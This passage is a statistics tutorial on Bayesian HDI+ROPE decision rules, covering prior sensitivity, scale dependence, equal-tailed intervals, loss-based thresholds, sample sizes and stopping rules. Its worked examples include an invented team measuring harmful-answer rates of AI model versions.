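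The HDI is stable, and a team that trusts its wide prior can rely on the interval. But the 89% probability of a change larger than 1 pp is less impressive given that the 10 pp prior already put it at 92%, so the data slightly lowered it. Liao and colleagues consider this mixture of two priors and their odds hard for even many statisticians to understand, and they leave open how best to choose the priors and odds. They do recommend reporting the posterior probability on each side of the limits.

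### The objection that estimation assumes a change

Supporters of Bayes factors think the interval's stability doesn't justify using a smooth prior. Such a prior gives zero probability to a change of exactly zero, so the analysis assumes from the start that there is some change and only estimates its size.

Wagenmakers, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *The Principle of Predictive Irrelevance*, illustrate this with one coin toss. A fair coin lands heads with a probability of one half, and so does a bent coin if nobody knows which way it is bent. One toss therefore gives no evidence about whether the coin is fair, and the Bayes factor is exactly 1. But if the prior for the bent coin favours extreme biases, the 95% HDI after one head runs from 66% to 100% heads. This excludes 50%, so a rule that rejects any value outside the HDI would reject fairness after a single toss.

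Campbell and Gustafson (2022), in *Bayes factors and posterior estimation*, argue that Bayes factors and credible intervals disagree only because people use different priors for each. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100. The Bayes factor slightly favours a fair coin, but the 95% credible interval for the probability of heads, from 50.2% to 69.1%, excludes 50%. Anyone who takes the Bayes factor to show which hypothesis is more likely has given the two equal prior odds, while anyone who reports this interval has assumed that the coin is certainly not fair. If the analyst uses equal prior odds for both methods, the posterior probability of a fair coin is 52%, and the interval runs from 50.0% to 67.6%, which includes 50%.

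The same correction has a large effect on Comparison 2. If the team puts half of its prior on exactly zero and spreads the rest with a standard deviation of 10 pp, the posterior probability of a change within ±1 pp rises from 11% to 50%.

Whether the team should ignore the null value depends on the intervention. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept doing so if the null value isn't plausible even as an approximation, which may be true of safety training that targets harmful answers. But it isn't enough that a change of exactly zero is implausible. According to *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013), the probability at zero can be spread over a narrow interval without much effect on the paradox. The team therefore has to decide how much probability belongs close to zero. For an update that only adds knowledge of a programming language, most of it may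 belong there. The prior with a 90% chance of a routine update and a 10% chance of a break puts most of its probability close to zero, and the interval rule can use it.

### Checking and reporting sensitivity

A sensitivity check repeats the analysis with other defensible priors. For a comparison of two rates, it could go like this:

1. Before testing, write down the main prior and the reasons for it, with a few alternatives. These might be a sceptical prior centred on zero, a wide one, and one based on earlier updates that leaves room for a break.
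2. Simulate changes from each prior and see whether they look believable. Flat priors fail here, since half of the simulated changes exceed 29 pp.
3. Compute the HDI, the verdict and the posterior probability inside the ROPE under every prior on the list.
4. Vary the width of the main prior until the verdict switches, and report the width at which it does.
5. Change the form of the prior as well as its width. Dablander and colleagues warn that varying only the settings can be misleading. In their most extreme cases, no setting of the independent priors they tried came near the log-odds results.

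For Comparison 2 and a ROPE of ±1 pp, the team could report that the verdict is "undecided" for every zero-centred normal prior with a standard deviation above 0.4 pp. With a ROPE of ±0.2 pp, it would have to report "changed" for standard deviations above 3.1 pp and "undecided" for smaller ones, except those below about 0.1 pp.

A team that also reports a Bayes factor should plot it against the width of the prior, as the replication study *Turning the hands of time again* does. Its Bayes factor increasingly favoured no effect as the prior widened, and was only about 1 even with the narrowest prior, so readers could see that no width would have produced support for an effect. For Comparison 2, no normal prior centred on zero gives a Bayes factor above 3.6 in favour of a change.

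*Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling* (2021) offers a quicker check for complicated models. The method raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, which strengthens or weakens it, and then does the same to the likelihood. With the 1 pp prior in Comparison 2, a power of 1.25 on the prior moves the estimated fall from 1.1 to 1.0 pp, and the same power on the likelihood moves it to 1.3 pp. Opposite movements like these suggest that the prior and the data conflict. The team doesn't have to replace a prior it chose deliberately, and replacing one because the verdict was unwelcome would be as bad as moving the limits of the ROPE.

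If the verdict depends on the prior, a larger test will often remove that dependence. With 2,000 answers on each side and the same observed rates as in Comparison 2, even the 1 pp prior gives an HDI from −2.6 to −0.4 pp. With a ROPE of ±0.2 pp, the verdict is then "changed" under both the 1 pp and the 10 pp prior.

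## Why the verdict can depend on the scale of measurement

Etz and colleagues object to the HDI+ROPE rule because two teams with the same prior, data and ROPE can reach different verdicts if one measures a rate as a probability and the other as odds. Different verdicts would be no surprise if the teams had different priors, since a prior expresses an opinion.

### One data set on three scales

In an invented example, triplets train a pet hamster to smell whether cheese is safe to eat. In a blinded test, the hamster gets 32 of 47 pieces right. The triplets use a flat prior and agree that a success rate between 47% and 53% would count as guessing.

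One of them, a psychologist, analyses the success rate as a probability. Another, a biostatistician, uses log odds. The third, a physician, uses odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a success rate of 50% becomes odds of 1 and 75% becomes odds of 3. Each converts the agreed ROPE exactly to the scale they use.

| Scale | ROPE | 95% HDI | The HDI converted to success rates | Verdict on guessing |
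|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.47 to 0.53 | 0.542 to 0.800 | 54.2% to 80.0% | Reject |
| Log odds | −0.12 to +0.12 | 0.14 to 1.35 | 53.5% to 79.4% | Reject, but only just |
| Odds | 0.887 to 1.128 | 1.02 to 3.61 | 50.5% to 78.3% | Undecided |

The ROPE covers the same success rates in every row, but the rates covered by the HDI change. On the odds scale, the HDI extends down to 50.5%, well inside the range that counts as guessing. Etz and colleagues took 32 out of 47 from the 2011 article in which Kruschke first described the rule, so they did not have to search for unusual data.

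### Why density changes and probability does not

"The success rate is below 53%" and "the odds are below 1.128" are the same claim, so they have the same posterior probability. But density is probability per unit of the scale, and changing the scale can stretch some parts more than others. The odds rise from 1.00 to 1.04 between success rates of 50% and 51%, and from 9.0 to 10.1 between 90% and 91%. The second interval is about 27 times as wide as the first on the odds scale, so the same amount of probability would have about 1/27 of the average density there.

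The correction factor is called the *Jacobian*. If $x$ is the old scale and $y$ the new one,

$$p(y) = p(x)\left|\frac{dx}{dy}\right|.$$

For the odds $\gamma = \theta/(1-\theta)$, the factor is $1/(1+\gamma)^2$. It multiplies the density by 0.25 at a success rate of 50%, by 0.09 at 70% and by 0.01 at 90%. High success rates lose the most density, which is why the physician's HDI is lower. The factor only keeps the total probability at 100% and contains no information about the hamster.

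Even the peak of the posterior depends on the scale. In the invented Comparison 1, the model gave 4 harmful answers to 100 prompts after training. With a flat prior, the density is highest at a rate of 4.0% on the probability scale and at 4.9% on the log-odds scale. Etz and colleagues conclude that density can't measure how plausible a value is, because the "most plausible" rate would then depend on which scale someone chose.

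To change the scale, an analyst converts each of the 100,000 simulated draws in a way that keeps them in the same order. An equal-tailed interval depends only on that order, so its ends are the same two draws as before. The HDI is the shortest window that holds 95% of the draws, and the conversion changes the distances between them, so a different window may now be the shortest. The loss function that Schwaferts and Augustin use to derive the HDI also depends on the scale, because it includes the length of the interval.

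Multiplying every value by the same constant does not change the verdict, as long as the analyst converts the ROPE too. Examples are writing 6% as 0.06 or reporting a fall of 2 pp as a change of −2 pp. Converting to logarithms, odds, powers or reciprocals can change the verdict even if the ROPE is converted. Standard models for yes-or-no data use log odds internally, so a team that uses one may get an HDI on that scale without having chosen it.

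### Ratios and rare behaviours

In practice, this problem does not affect the team's verdicts in percentage points, because equal-tailed intervals for Comparisons 1 to 4 are almost the same as the HDIs and give the same verdicts with a ROPE of ±1 pp.

Ratios are less safe. Suppose the team decides that two rates are practically equal if neither is more than 5% higher than the other, in relative terms. The ROPE for the ratio of the rates then runs from 0.95 to 1.05. Comparison 2, in which harmful answers fell from 60 to 38 in 1,000, now gives two verdicts:

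- If the team divides the new rate by the old one, the HDI runs from 0.41 to 0.91, wholly outside the ROPE, and the verdict is "changed".
- If it divides the old rate by the new one, the HDI runs from 1.01 to 2.26 and overlaps the ROPE, so the verdict is "undecided".

Even with limits that are symmetrical as ratios, like the drug regulators' 0.8 and 1.25, an HDI can depend on which number is the numerator. By contrast, the two equal-tailed intervals for Comparison 2, 0.43 to 0.94 and 1.06 to 2.34, are reciprocals of each other, and both lead to "changed".

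The scale matters most for behaviours so rare that they never appear in the test. In Result 5 the model gave no harmful answers to 100 prompts. Suppose this time the team would tolerate a rate of up to 3%, so the ROPE runs from 0% to 3%. The prior is flat throughout, and a different prior would also move the interval's limits.

| Interval for Result 5 | Rates it contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
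| HDI on the rate | 0% to 2.9% | Practically zero |
| HDI on the log odds | 0.04% to 4.6% | Undecided |
| HDI on the number of requests per harmful answer | 0.05% to 10% | Undecided |
| Equal-tailed interval on any of these scales | 0.03% to 3.6% | Undecided |

The log-odds scale spreads out rates near zero. The step from 0.01% to 0.1% is about as long as the step from 0.1% to 1%, and a rate of exactly zero is at minus infinity. The density is tiny at the far left of this scale, so the 95% HDI leaves out the lowest rates and includes higher ones instead.

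The third row applies if safety is described as the number of requests per harmful answer. Its HDI runs from about 10 to about 1,970, so it includes a harmful-answer rate of 10%. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of seeing no harmful answers in 100 requests would be less than 1 in 30,000.

More data will eventually settle the verdict, but how much the team needs depends on the scale. If none of the answers are harmful, the HDI on the rate falls entirely below 3% after 98 prompts, the equal-tailed interval after 121, and the HDI on the log odds after about 155.

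### Equal-tailed intervals as a repair

As a "quick fix", Etz and colleagues suggest replacing the HDI with an equal-tailed interval and keeping the ROPE and the three possible verdicts. Most Bayesian software already prints equal-tailed intervals, and Etz and colleagues provide a few lines of code for users of Kruschke's programs. For the hamster, the equal-tailed interval runs from 53.8% to 79.6% whichever scale the triplets use, and all three would reject guessing.

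Kruschke gave his main objection to equal-tailed intervals in a blog post, *Why to use highest density intervals instead of equal tailed intervals* (2012). A correspondent had hospital data on bed sores and could not understand why many hospitals with no cases had intervals that excluded zero. Kruschke suspected that the intervals were equal-tailed. A 95% equal-tailed interval always cuts off the lowest 2.5% of the posterior, so it would exclude a zero rate of harmful answers even after a model had given a million harmless ones.

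The equal-tailed interval's exclusion of zero matters little with a ROPE from 0% to 3%, because the lower end of the interval is still inside the ROPE. It matters more when the tolerance is very strict. Suppose a public chatbot is allowed to give a harmful answer to at most one harmful request in 5,000, or 0.02%. The equal-tailed interval for Result 5 starts at 0.025%, wholly above the ROPE, so the team would have to reject "practically zero" even though the model gave no harmful answers in the test. The HDI on the rate still includes zero and gives the more sensible verdict of "undecided".

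A one-sided interval works better for results like this. It runs from zero to an upper limit chosen so that the true rate has a 95% probability of being at or below it. This limit, 2.9% for Result 5, is the same rate on every scale. On the probability scale, the interval happens to match the HDI. Because the interval always includes zero, it can show that a behaviour is rare enough but never that it is too common, so a team that also wants to detect excessive rates needs a separate lower bound.

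Kruschke returned to the subject in *decisions from posterior distributions* (2013), using two skewed posteriors. In one, only 2.0% of the probability lies below zero, so the equal-tailed rule rejects zero, although zero has a high density and is well inside the HDI. In the other, 3.0% lies below zero, so the equal-tailed rule does not reject zero, although the density there is low and the HDI excludes it. He found the HDI's verdicts more intuitive in both cases. The examples are persuasive if the reader already treats density as credibility, the assumption Etz and colleagues dispute.

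A reader's comment under the post gives equal-tailed intervals a justification in terms of losses. The loss behind the HDI has a fixed penalty for missing the true value, so a near miss costs as much as a wild one. If the penalty instead grows with the distance of the miss, the best interval is one with fixed probabilities in its tails. Suppose the penalty is $c$ times the distance. Moving the upper end $b$ outwards by a tiny step adds the length of that step to the loss and saves $c$ times the same length whenever the true value lies above $b$. The extension stops being worthwhile when

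$$P(\delta > b \mid \text{data}) = 1/c.$$

The same holds at the lower end, and $c = 40$ leaves 2.5% on each side. A penalty that grows with the size of the mistake seems closer to what a safety team cares about, because promising a rate below 3% is worse when the true rate is 10% than when it is 3.1%.

### Posterior mass in the ROPE as a repair

Etz and colleagues also suggest computing the posterior probability that the true value lies in the ROPE, instead of using an interval. This *posterior mass* is the same on every scale. For the hamster it is about 2%.

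Kruschke described such a rule in the supplement to *Rejecting or Accepting Parameter Values in Bayesian Estimation*. According to Schwaferts and Augustin, the analyst accepts the null value if more than 95% of the posterior lies in the ROPE, rejects it if less than 5% does, and otherwise stays undecided. They consider this rule closer to the practical purpose of a decision than the interval rule, but they call its thresholds arbitrary.

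The mass rule reaches a decision more readily than the interval rule. If the team narrowed its ROPE for Comparison 4 to ±0.88 pp, the HDI of −0.92 to −0.08 pp would extend slightly below the ROPE, and the interval rule would give "undecided". But about 96% of the posterior would lie in the ROPE, so the mass rule would accept "practically unchanged". The HDI leaves out about 2.5% of the posterior on each side, while the mass rule allows the excluded 5% to be divided in any way, even all on one side. This makes the mass rule similar to TOST, which uses a 90% interval.

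The mass rule also rejects more readily than the interval rule. In a simulated comparison of two groups of 50, Kelter obtained a 95% HDI from 0.03 to 0.80 for the standardised difference. This interval overlaps a ROPE of ±0.1, so the interval rule gives no decision. The mass rule rejects because only 3.16% of the posterior lies in the ROPE.

This readiness is dangerous when the data are poor, because a narrow ROPE contains little of a wide posterior, wherever the posterior is centred. If a model answers 1 of 5 prompts harmfully before training and 1 of 5 after, the observed change is zero. But with flat priors, the posterior probability of a change within ±1 pp is only 3.6%, so the mass rule gives "changed". The flat priors alone put about 2% in that range, so the rule would have given the same verdict before the team ran any tests. The interval rule gives "undecided" both before and after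 the tests.

Etz and colleagues mention a Bayes factor for "inside the ROPE" against "outside it" as another option that does not depend on the scale. It corrects this fault because it measures how far the data moved the probability. In the test with 5 prompts on each side, the probability inside the ROPE rose from 2% to 3.6%, which gives a Bayes factor of about 1.9 to 1 in favour of no meaningful change. For Result 5 with the strict limit of 0.02%, the probability that the model meets the limit rose from 0.02% to 2%. The mass rule would reject "practically zero", but the Bayes factor supports it by about 100 to 1. Like all Bayes factors, this one depends strongly on the prior.

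### A cannabis-prevention trial

Etz and colleagues applied posterior mass to published results. *Universal cannabis outcomes from the Climate and Preventure (CAP) study* (Newton, Teesson and colleagues, 2018) reported a trial with 2,190 students at 26 Australian high schools. The students were in one of three prevention programmes or a control group, and the researchers followed them for three years. An ordinary significance test showed no difference in cannabis use or related harms between the control group and the programmes.

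To see whether this was evidence of no effect, Newton and colleagues applied the HDI+ROPE rule to the *odds ratio*, which divides the odds in one group by the odds in another and equals 1 if the groups do not differ. Their ROPE ran from 0.9 to 1.1. The HDIs overlapped it partly, and they concluded that their non-significant results were ambiguous. The re-analysis adds the probabilities:

| Months after the baseline measurement | Median odds ratio | 95% HDI | Probability below 0.9 | Probability in the ROPE | Probability above 1.1 |
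|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.74 to 1.02 | 64.6% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| 12 | 0.76 | 0.54 to 1.02 | 85.1% | 13.8% | 1.1% |
| 24 | 0.58 | 0.27 to 1.01 | 91.3% | 6.1% | 2.6% |
| 36 | 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.99 | 92.9% | 4.0% | 3.1% |

Etz and colleagues point out that the probability that the odds ratio lies in the ROPE falls to 4.0% by 36 months, so one can be fairly confident that it lies outside, despite the wide HDI. The 5% threshold would change the verdict at 36 months from "undecided" to "reject", but the verdict at 24 months would still be "undecided".

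The two repairs give different results for this trial. At 36 months, 3.1% of the posterior lies above 1.1. An equal-tailed interval leaves out only 2.5% on that side, so its upper end lies above 1.1 and the verdict stays "undecided". The probability in the ROPE fell partly because the estimate moved away from 1, and partly because the HDI became about three times as wide, since a wider posterior leaves less probability in a narrow ROPE. The probability below 0.9 is more informative. It rose from 64.6% to 92.9%, which suggests a difference in one direction but falls short of 95%.

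### How far the objection reaches

A change of scale can't turn "reject" into "accept". If the HDI lies wholly inside the ROPE on one scale, at least 95% of the posterior is inside the ROPE. If the HDI lay wholly outside it on another scale, at least 95% would also have to be outside, which is impossible because the two shares can't total more than 100%. At worst, a change of scale can switch the verdict between a decision and "undecided", as in the hamster example. Etz and colleagues find this "not very comforting", and a developer might agree if an undecided verdict delays a release for more tests.

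The disagreement also fades as the posterior narrows, because any smooth change of scale stretches a short enough range almost evenly. The exception is a test that finds no harmful answers. With $N$ prompts, the upper end of the HDI is close to $3.0/N$ when computed on the rate, and $4.8/N$ when computed on the log odds and converted back to a rate. The second is about 1.6 times the first however large the test is.

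Kruschke concedes that HDIs depend on the scale. In the 2013 post, he answers that most quantities have a meaningful scale, and that people want to know what is credible on that scale rather than on a meaningless transformation of it. A passage from his textbook, which he quotes under the 2012 post, makes the same case for the "canonical scale of the data". He doesn't call HDIs or equal-tailed intervals correct or incorrect, and he agrees that equal-tailed intervals suit anyone whose priority is independence from the scale.

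Etz and colleagues reply that no scale is the true one and that another meaningful scale always exists. They give examples from educational testing and DNA evolution, where researchers already use two or three versions of the same model. A commenter on Kruschke's 2013 post mentions astronomers, who may describe an oscillation by its period or its frequency and would want the same conclusion from both.

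For harmful answers, the rate is arguably the meaningful scale, because the expected number of harmful answers is proportional to it. But a security team might care more about a determined attacker who makes 200 independent attempts, each with a chance of success equal to the rate $\theta$. The relevant quantity is then the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, $1-(1-\theta)^{200}$. After Result 5, the HDI for this probability runs from about 10% to 100%. Converted back to rates of harmful answers, it runs from 0.05% to 100% and excludes zero, although the model refused all 100 requests. The HDI is therefore useless on this scale, even though the scale is meaningful to the people who use it. An equal-tailed interval on the same scale runs from about 5% to 99.9%, which corresponds to the familiar rates of 0.03% to 3.6%.

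A team that prefers the HDI should therefore state the scale when it sets the ROPE, before it sees the results. It should convert any output in log odds back to that scale before computing the HDI. It can then compute the equal-tailed interval from the same simulated values. If the two intervals lead to different verdicts, the result is too close to the limit for the team to rely on either verdict.

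## Costs of error, error rates and the data needed

When a result lies close to a limit of the ROPE, the team may still have to act on it. The team can mistake a harmless update for a harmful one and waste a safety review, or it can release a model that has become noticeably worse. The interval rule uses a 95% HDI regardless of which mistake is more serious.

### Expected loss

Decision theory attaches a *loss* to each combination of an action and a true state of the world. The loss measures how bad the outcome would be, in money or any other unit. Because the team doesn't know the true change $\delta$, it averages the losses of an action $a$ over the posterior, which gives the action's *expected loss*:

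$$\rho(a)=\int L(\delta,a)\,p(\delta\mid\text{data})\,d\delta.$$

The best action is the one with the smallest expected loss.

A team can seldom write down the loss for every possible size of change. Schwaferts and Augustin use the ROPE to simplify the problem. They treat all changes inside it as equally harmless and all changes outside it as equally serious, and they set the loss of a correct decision to zero. Two costs remain, $M$ for a missed change and $F$ for a false alarm:

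| Action | True change inside the ROPE | True change outside the ROPE |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as if unchanged | 0 | $M$ |
| Act as if changed | $F$ | 0 |

Let $P$ be the posterior probability that the change lies in the ROPE. Carrying on has an expected loss of $M(1-P)$, and acting as if the model had changed has an expected loss of $FP$. Carrying on is therefore better when

$$\frac{P}{1-P} > \frac{M}{F}.$$

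An HDI inside the ROPE guarantees only that $P$ is at least 95%. If $P$ is exactly 95%, the left side is 19. If a missed change then costs more than 19 times as much as a false alarm, the interval rule accepts "practically unchanged" when the team would do better to act as if the model had changed.

Ratios above 19 are plausible in safety work. Suppose repeating the safety review costs $20,000, while releasing a model that has become noticeably worse costs $1 million. The ratio is 50, so the team should carry on only if $P$ is above 98%. At 96%, the expected loss is $40,000 from carrying on and $19,200 from repeating the review.

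In Comparison 4, where harmful answers fell from 1,000 to 900 in 20,000, about 1% of the posterior lies outside the ROPE of ±1 pp. Acceptance is then right as long as a missed change is no more than about 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The 1% overstates the danger, because it consists of falls larger than 1 pp, which do little harm if missed. If the team mainly fears rises, it should use the probability of a rise of more than 1 pp instead. This probability is practically zero for Comparison 4 and 18% for Comparison 1, where harmful answers fell from 6 to 4 in 100. The team should therefore repeat its review after Comparison 1 if a missed rise is more than about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm, even though the observed rate went down.

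### Where the thresholds of the two rules come from

Few teams could defend a ratio of exactly 50. Schwaferts and Augustin let the analyst give a range of ratios and withhold a decision if ratios in the range lead to different actions. With a range from 5 to 30, the team would carry on if $P$ is above 96.8%, act if it is below 83.3%, and stay undecided in between.

If a missed change could be anywhere from 1/19 to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the thresholds are 95% and 5%, the same as in the rule based on posterior mass in the ROPE. That rule therefore suits a team that can't narrow this range, but a safety team usually can.

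The interval rule has no such connection to costs. Schwaferts and Augustin show that it minimises a loss with two parts. One is the interval-length loss that leads to the HDI. The other is a loss for classifying the interval as inside, outside or overlapping the ROPE, which is smaller when the classification is correct. The correct and wrong classifications can have any two losses as long as the wrong one's is larger, so the team's knowledge of real costs can't affect the verdict. If the three correct classifications had different losses, the best interval might no longer be the HDI.

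This loss suits someone who wants to know where the HDI lies relative to the ROPE. A team deciding about a release can choose what to do using $P$ and its own losses from each kind of error.

Staying undecided also has a cost, because more tests take money and time. The table puts an upper limit on what those tests are worth. In the example with $P$ at 96%, the best available action has an expected loss of $19,200. Perfect knowledge of the true change would reduce that to zero, so no further test can be worth more than $19,200.

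### How many answers acceptance takes

Before the rule can accept "practically unchanged", the HDI has to be narrow enough to fit inside the ROPE. For two versions with behaviour rates close to $p$ and $n$ independent answers each, the standard error of the change is approximately

$$s=\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With flat priors and a large test, the HDI extends about $1.96s$ to either side of the observed change $d$. It lies inside a ROPE of $\pm\Delta$ when

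$$|d|+1.96s<\Delta.$$

The easiest case is an observed change of exactly zero, which leaves $1.96s<\Delta$. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n>\frac{1.96^2\times 2p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}.$$

At a rate of 5% and a ROPE of ±1 percentage point, the HDI for the difference between versions is as wide as the ROPE when each version gives about 3,650 answers. A team that tests exactly that many has almost no chance of accepting practical equivalence, because even the slightest observed difference pushes the HDI past one of the ROPE's limits.

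For an 80% chance of acceptance when the true change is zero, the rule has to tolerate most of the chance variation in $d$. An estimate falls within 1.28 standard errors of the truth 80% of the time, so $\Delta$ must be at least $1.28s+1.96s$, or $3.24s$. Replacing 1.96 with 3.24 in the formula gives about 10,000 answers per version. If the true change isn't zero but half of the limit, the requirement triples:

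| ROPE | Minimum if the observed change is zero | For an 80% chance if the true change is zero | For an 80% chance if the true change is half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.1 pp | 365,000 | 1 million | 3 million |
| ±0.5 pp | 14,600 | 40,000 | 119,000 |
| ±1 pp | 3,650 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| ±2 pp | 910 | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| ±5 pp | 150 | 400 | 1,200 |

All figures are numbers of answers per version, assuming about 5% of answers are harmful. The formula is only approximate in the bottom row, because 150 answers would include only seven or eight harmful ones. Comparison 4 had 20,000 answers per version, so if the rate truly fell by 0.5 percentage points, the team had about a 65% chance of getting an acceptance, as it did.

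Halving the margin quadruples the number of answers needed, because $\Delta$ is squared. If the behaviour occurs half the time, the team needs about 53,000 answers instead of 10,000. A rare behaviour varies less but usually needs a narrower margin. At a rate of 0.5% with a ROPE of ±0.1 pp, the team would need about 105,000 answers per version.

Old results can reduce the number of new answers needed. A team that already has 100,000 answers from the earlier version needs only about 5,250 from the new one, instead of 10,000. Related prompts increase the number needed because they provide less information than the same number of independent prompts.

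Tests of this size are affordable when they consist of short questions to a chatbot, but not when the model has to carry out long tasks with software tools. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, notes that the computation for a single task costs hundreds of dollars in some of these longer tests. At $200 a task, 10,000 attempts would cost $2 million, so a developer could not realistically use such tests to show a change of less than 1 pp.

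The interval rule also needs more data than an ordinary significance test to reach a verdict of "changed". To detect a true change of 2 pp, it has to distinguish that change from 1 pp, rather than from zero as the significance test does. The distance is half as large, so the rule needs about four times as many answers for the same chance of success.

### False alarms and missed changes

Suppose the standard error of the change is 0.5 pp, which takes about 3,800 answers per version at a rate of 5%. A significance test at the 5% level reports a change if the observed one is larger than $1.96\times0.5$, or 0.98 pp. With a ROPE of ±1 pp, the interval rule needs an observed change of more than 1.98 pp for "changed" and less than 0.02 pp for "practically unchanged". The chances of each outcome follow from the normal distribution:

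| True change | Significant at 5% | Rule: "changed" | Rule: "undecided" | Rule: "practically unchanged" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 5% | Under 0.01% | 97% | 3% |
| 0.5 pp | 17% | 0.2% | 98% | 2% |
| 1 pp | 52% | 2.5% | 97% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 pp | 85% | 17% | 83% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 pp | 98% | 52% | 48% | Practically zero |
| 3 pp | Practically 100% | 98% | 2% | Practically zero |

The interval rule almost never raises a false alarm, but it misses most changes of 1.5 pp, a size the team has said it cares about. It usually leaves the missed changes undecided and rarely calls them negligible. It also leaves undecided nearly all updates whose true change is zero, so an undecided verdict from a test of this size gives the team very little information. A team that releases the model whenever the verdict isn't "changed" would release 83% of the updates that raise harmful answers by 1.5 pp.

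The significance test detects many more of these changes. It also reports a change 17% of the time when the true change is 0.5 percentage points, which the team considers negligible.

More data makes the rule better at both accepting equivalence and detecting change. With about 24,000 answers per version, which gives a standard error of 0.2 pp, the rule accepts equivalence more than 99% of the time when the true change is zero, and detects a true change of 1.5 pp about 71% of the time.

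### Testing many behaviours at once

Developers usually test for many behaviours after an update, such as flattery, refusals of harmless requests and several types of harmful answer. Suppose they test 50 behaviours with a standard error of 0.5 pp each, and the update changed none of them. The significance test would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 92%. The interval rule would produce about 0.004 on average, or one false alarm in roughly 270 such updates.

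The usual way to limit false alarms across many significance tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 50 tests, each p-value has to be below 0.001, and the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%. The corrected test detects a change of 1.5 pp only 39% of the time, though this is still more than twice the interval rule's 17%. If the developer can easily retest whatever the first round flags, the uncorrected test may be a better first screen, because a false alarm then leads only to a second test.

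The ROPE gives less protection against wrong acceptances. In a large test, a behaviour that changed by just over 1 pp has up to a 2.5% chance of a "practically unchanged" verdict. If all 50 behaviours had changed by that amount, the rule could wrongly accept one or two. Showing that several versions of a model are all equivalent raises a similar problem. *Multiplicity Equivalence Testing* (2020) builds on a correction that divides the threshold by $k^2/4$ when comparing the averages of $k$ groups. Ten versions form 45 pairs, but the correction divides by only 25 because at most 25 pairs can differ by exactly the margin, where wrong acceptance is most likely. In a large test, pairs that differ by much more almost never pass.

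### Looking at the results as they come in

So far the sample size of each test has been fixed in advance. A team that checks results as they arrive may be tempted to stop as soon as they support a verdict. With significance tests, this raises the false alarm rate, because each look is another opportunity for random variation to produce a significant result. If behaviour hasn't changed, testing at the 5% level at five evenly spaced looks produces a false alarm about 14% of the time.

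Stopping when the results look good can make wrong verdicts more frequent, even though it doesn't change how the posterior is calculated. The posterior after 500 answers is the same whether the team planned to stop there or stopped because it liked the results. Bayesians often regard such stopping as harmless, and Kelter lists the freedom to do it among the main attractions of Bayesian statistics, because the result doesn't depend on the researcher's intentions. *HDI+ROPE (with minimum precision)*, by the monitoring company NannyML, gives the example of a coin that lands heads four times in a row. With a flat prior, the HDI for the probability of heads then runs from 55% to 100%. This lies entirely outside a ROPE of 48% to 52%, so the verdict is that the coin is biased, but a fair coin gives four identical results in its first four flips one time in eight.

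Kazin (2026), in *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals*, simulated a fair coin with a ROPE of 45% to 55%. After a minimum number of flips, such as 30, the interval rule was checked at every flip until it gave a verdict. Even with that precaution, about 6% of the runs ended in a false rejection. One hand-picked run shows how much depends on when someone stops:

- After 126 flips, 63.5% were heads and the HDI ran from 55.1% to 71.8%, so the rule rejected fairness.
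- After 598 flips, the HDI overlapped a limit of the ROPE, so the verdict was "undecided".
- After 804 flips, 51.5% were heads and the HDI ran from 48.0% to 54.9%, so the rule accepted fairness.

Most false rejections happen at early looks, when the HDI is much wider than the ROPE. The ROPE then makes little difference, and the rule resembles a significance test. A single look at a fair coin gives a false rejection about 1.6% of the time after 30 flips and about 0.001% of the time after 600. Later looks therefore add almost nothing to the total false rejection rate, whereas repeated significance tests would eventually reject any true null value if the looks continued forever.

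Kelter's claim and Kazin's result are compatible because they concern different averages. If the true values varied as the prior assumes, posterior probabilities would be correct on average whenever the researcher stopped. Kazin's coin, however, is fair in every run. A flat prior gives only a 10% probability to rates between 45% and 55%, so it is a poor fit for someone who mostly tests fair coins, or for a team whose updates mostly change nothing. Such a team can reduce false alarms by using a prior that puts more probability near zero change, or by collecting more data before it first checks the results.

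### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Kruschke's solution, as Kazin describes it, is to stop collecting data when the HDI narrows to a width chosen in advance, and only then apply the rule. The stopping point then depends little on which verdict the data support. In Kazin's simulation with a target width of 8 percentage points, this removed the false rejections but left 62% of the runs undecided.

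That figure follows from the target HDI width of 8 points, which takes about 600 flips to reach. An HDI of that width fits inside the 10-point-wide ROPE only if its centre is within 1 point of 50%. After 600 flips, the share of heads has a standard error of about 2 points, so it falls that close to 50% only about 38% of the time.

Kazin proposes collecting data until the HDI is narrow enough and the rule also gives a verdict. This lowered the share of undecided runs to 2%, still without false rejections, and the median run needed only 5% more flips. The median may understate the extra data needed, since the 38% of runs that got a verdict at once needed no extra flips. A team planning its budget should also look at the longest runs.

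The invented team needs about 5,700 answers per version to get an HDI 1.6 pp wide, which gives the same 38% chance of acceptance when nothing has changed. Narrowing the HDI to 1 pp, half the width of the ROPE, takes about 14,600 answers per version and raises that chance to 95%.

Pilditch, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, built precision-based stopping into a program for testing language models. The program stops sampling a prompt or group of prompts when the 97% credible interval is narrower than a chosen width, or when further answers have almost stopped narrowing it. The evaluation covered nine combinations of score type and performance level, each with about 200 test items and ten answers per item. With a target width of 5 points, the program would have made 57% to 97% of the answers unnecessary. Scores from the shortened runs differed from those of the full runs by 0.6 points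 on average and 2.2 points at most.

These savings don't apply to a ROPE of ±1 pp, because two estimates with intervals 5 points wide can't show that a change lies inside a range only 2 points wide. The scores agree partly because the answers in each shortened run were a subset of those in the full run.

Interval width is a poor guide to whether there are enough answers to judge a rare behaviour, because intervals near zero narrow quickly. With a flat prior and no harmful answers, about 80 answers are enough for a 97% interval less than 5 percentage points wide. Yet a model that gives a harmful answer to one request in 200 has a 67% chance of giving none in 80. Pilditch's program therefore multiplies the width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%, so it would require more than 400 answers in this case. None of the nine main tests had a rate that low, so Pilditch checked this adjustment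 separately.

### A true change at the limit

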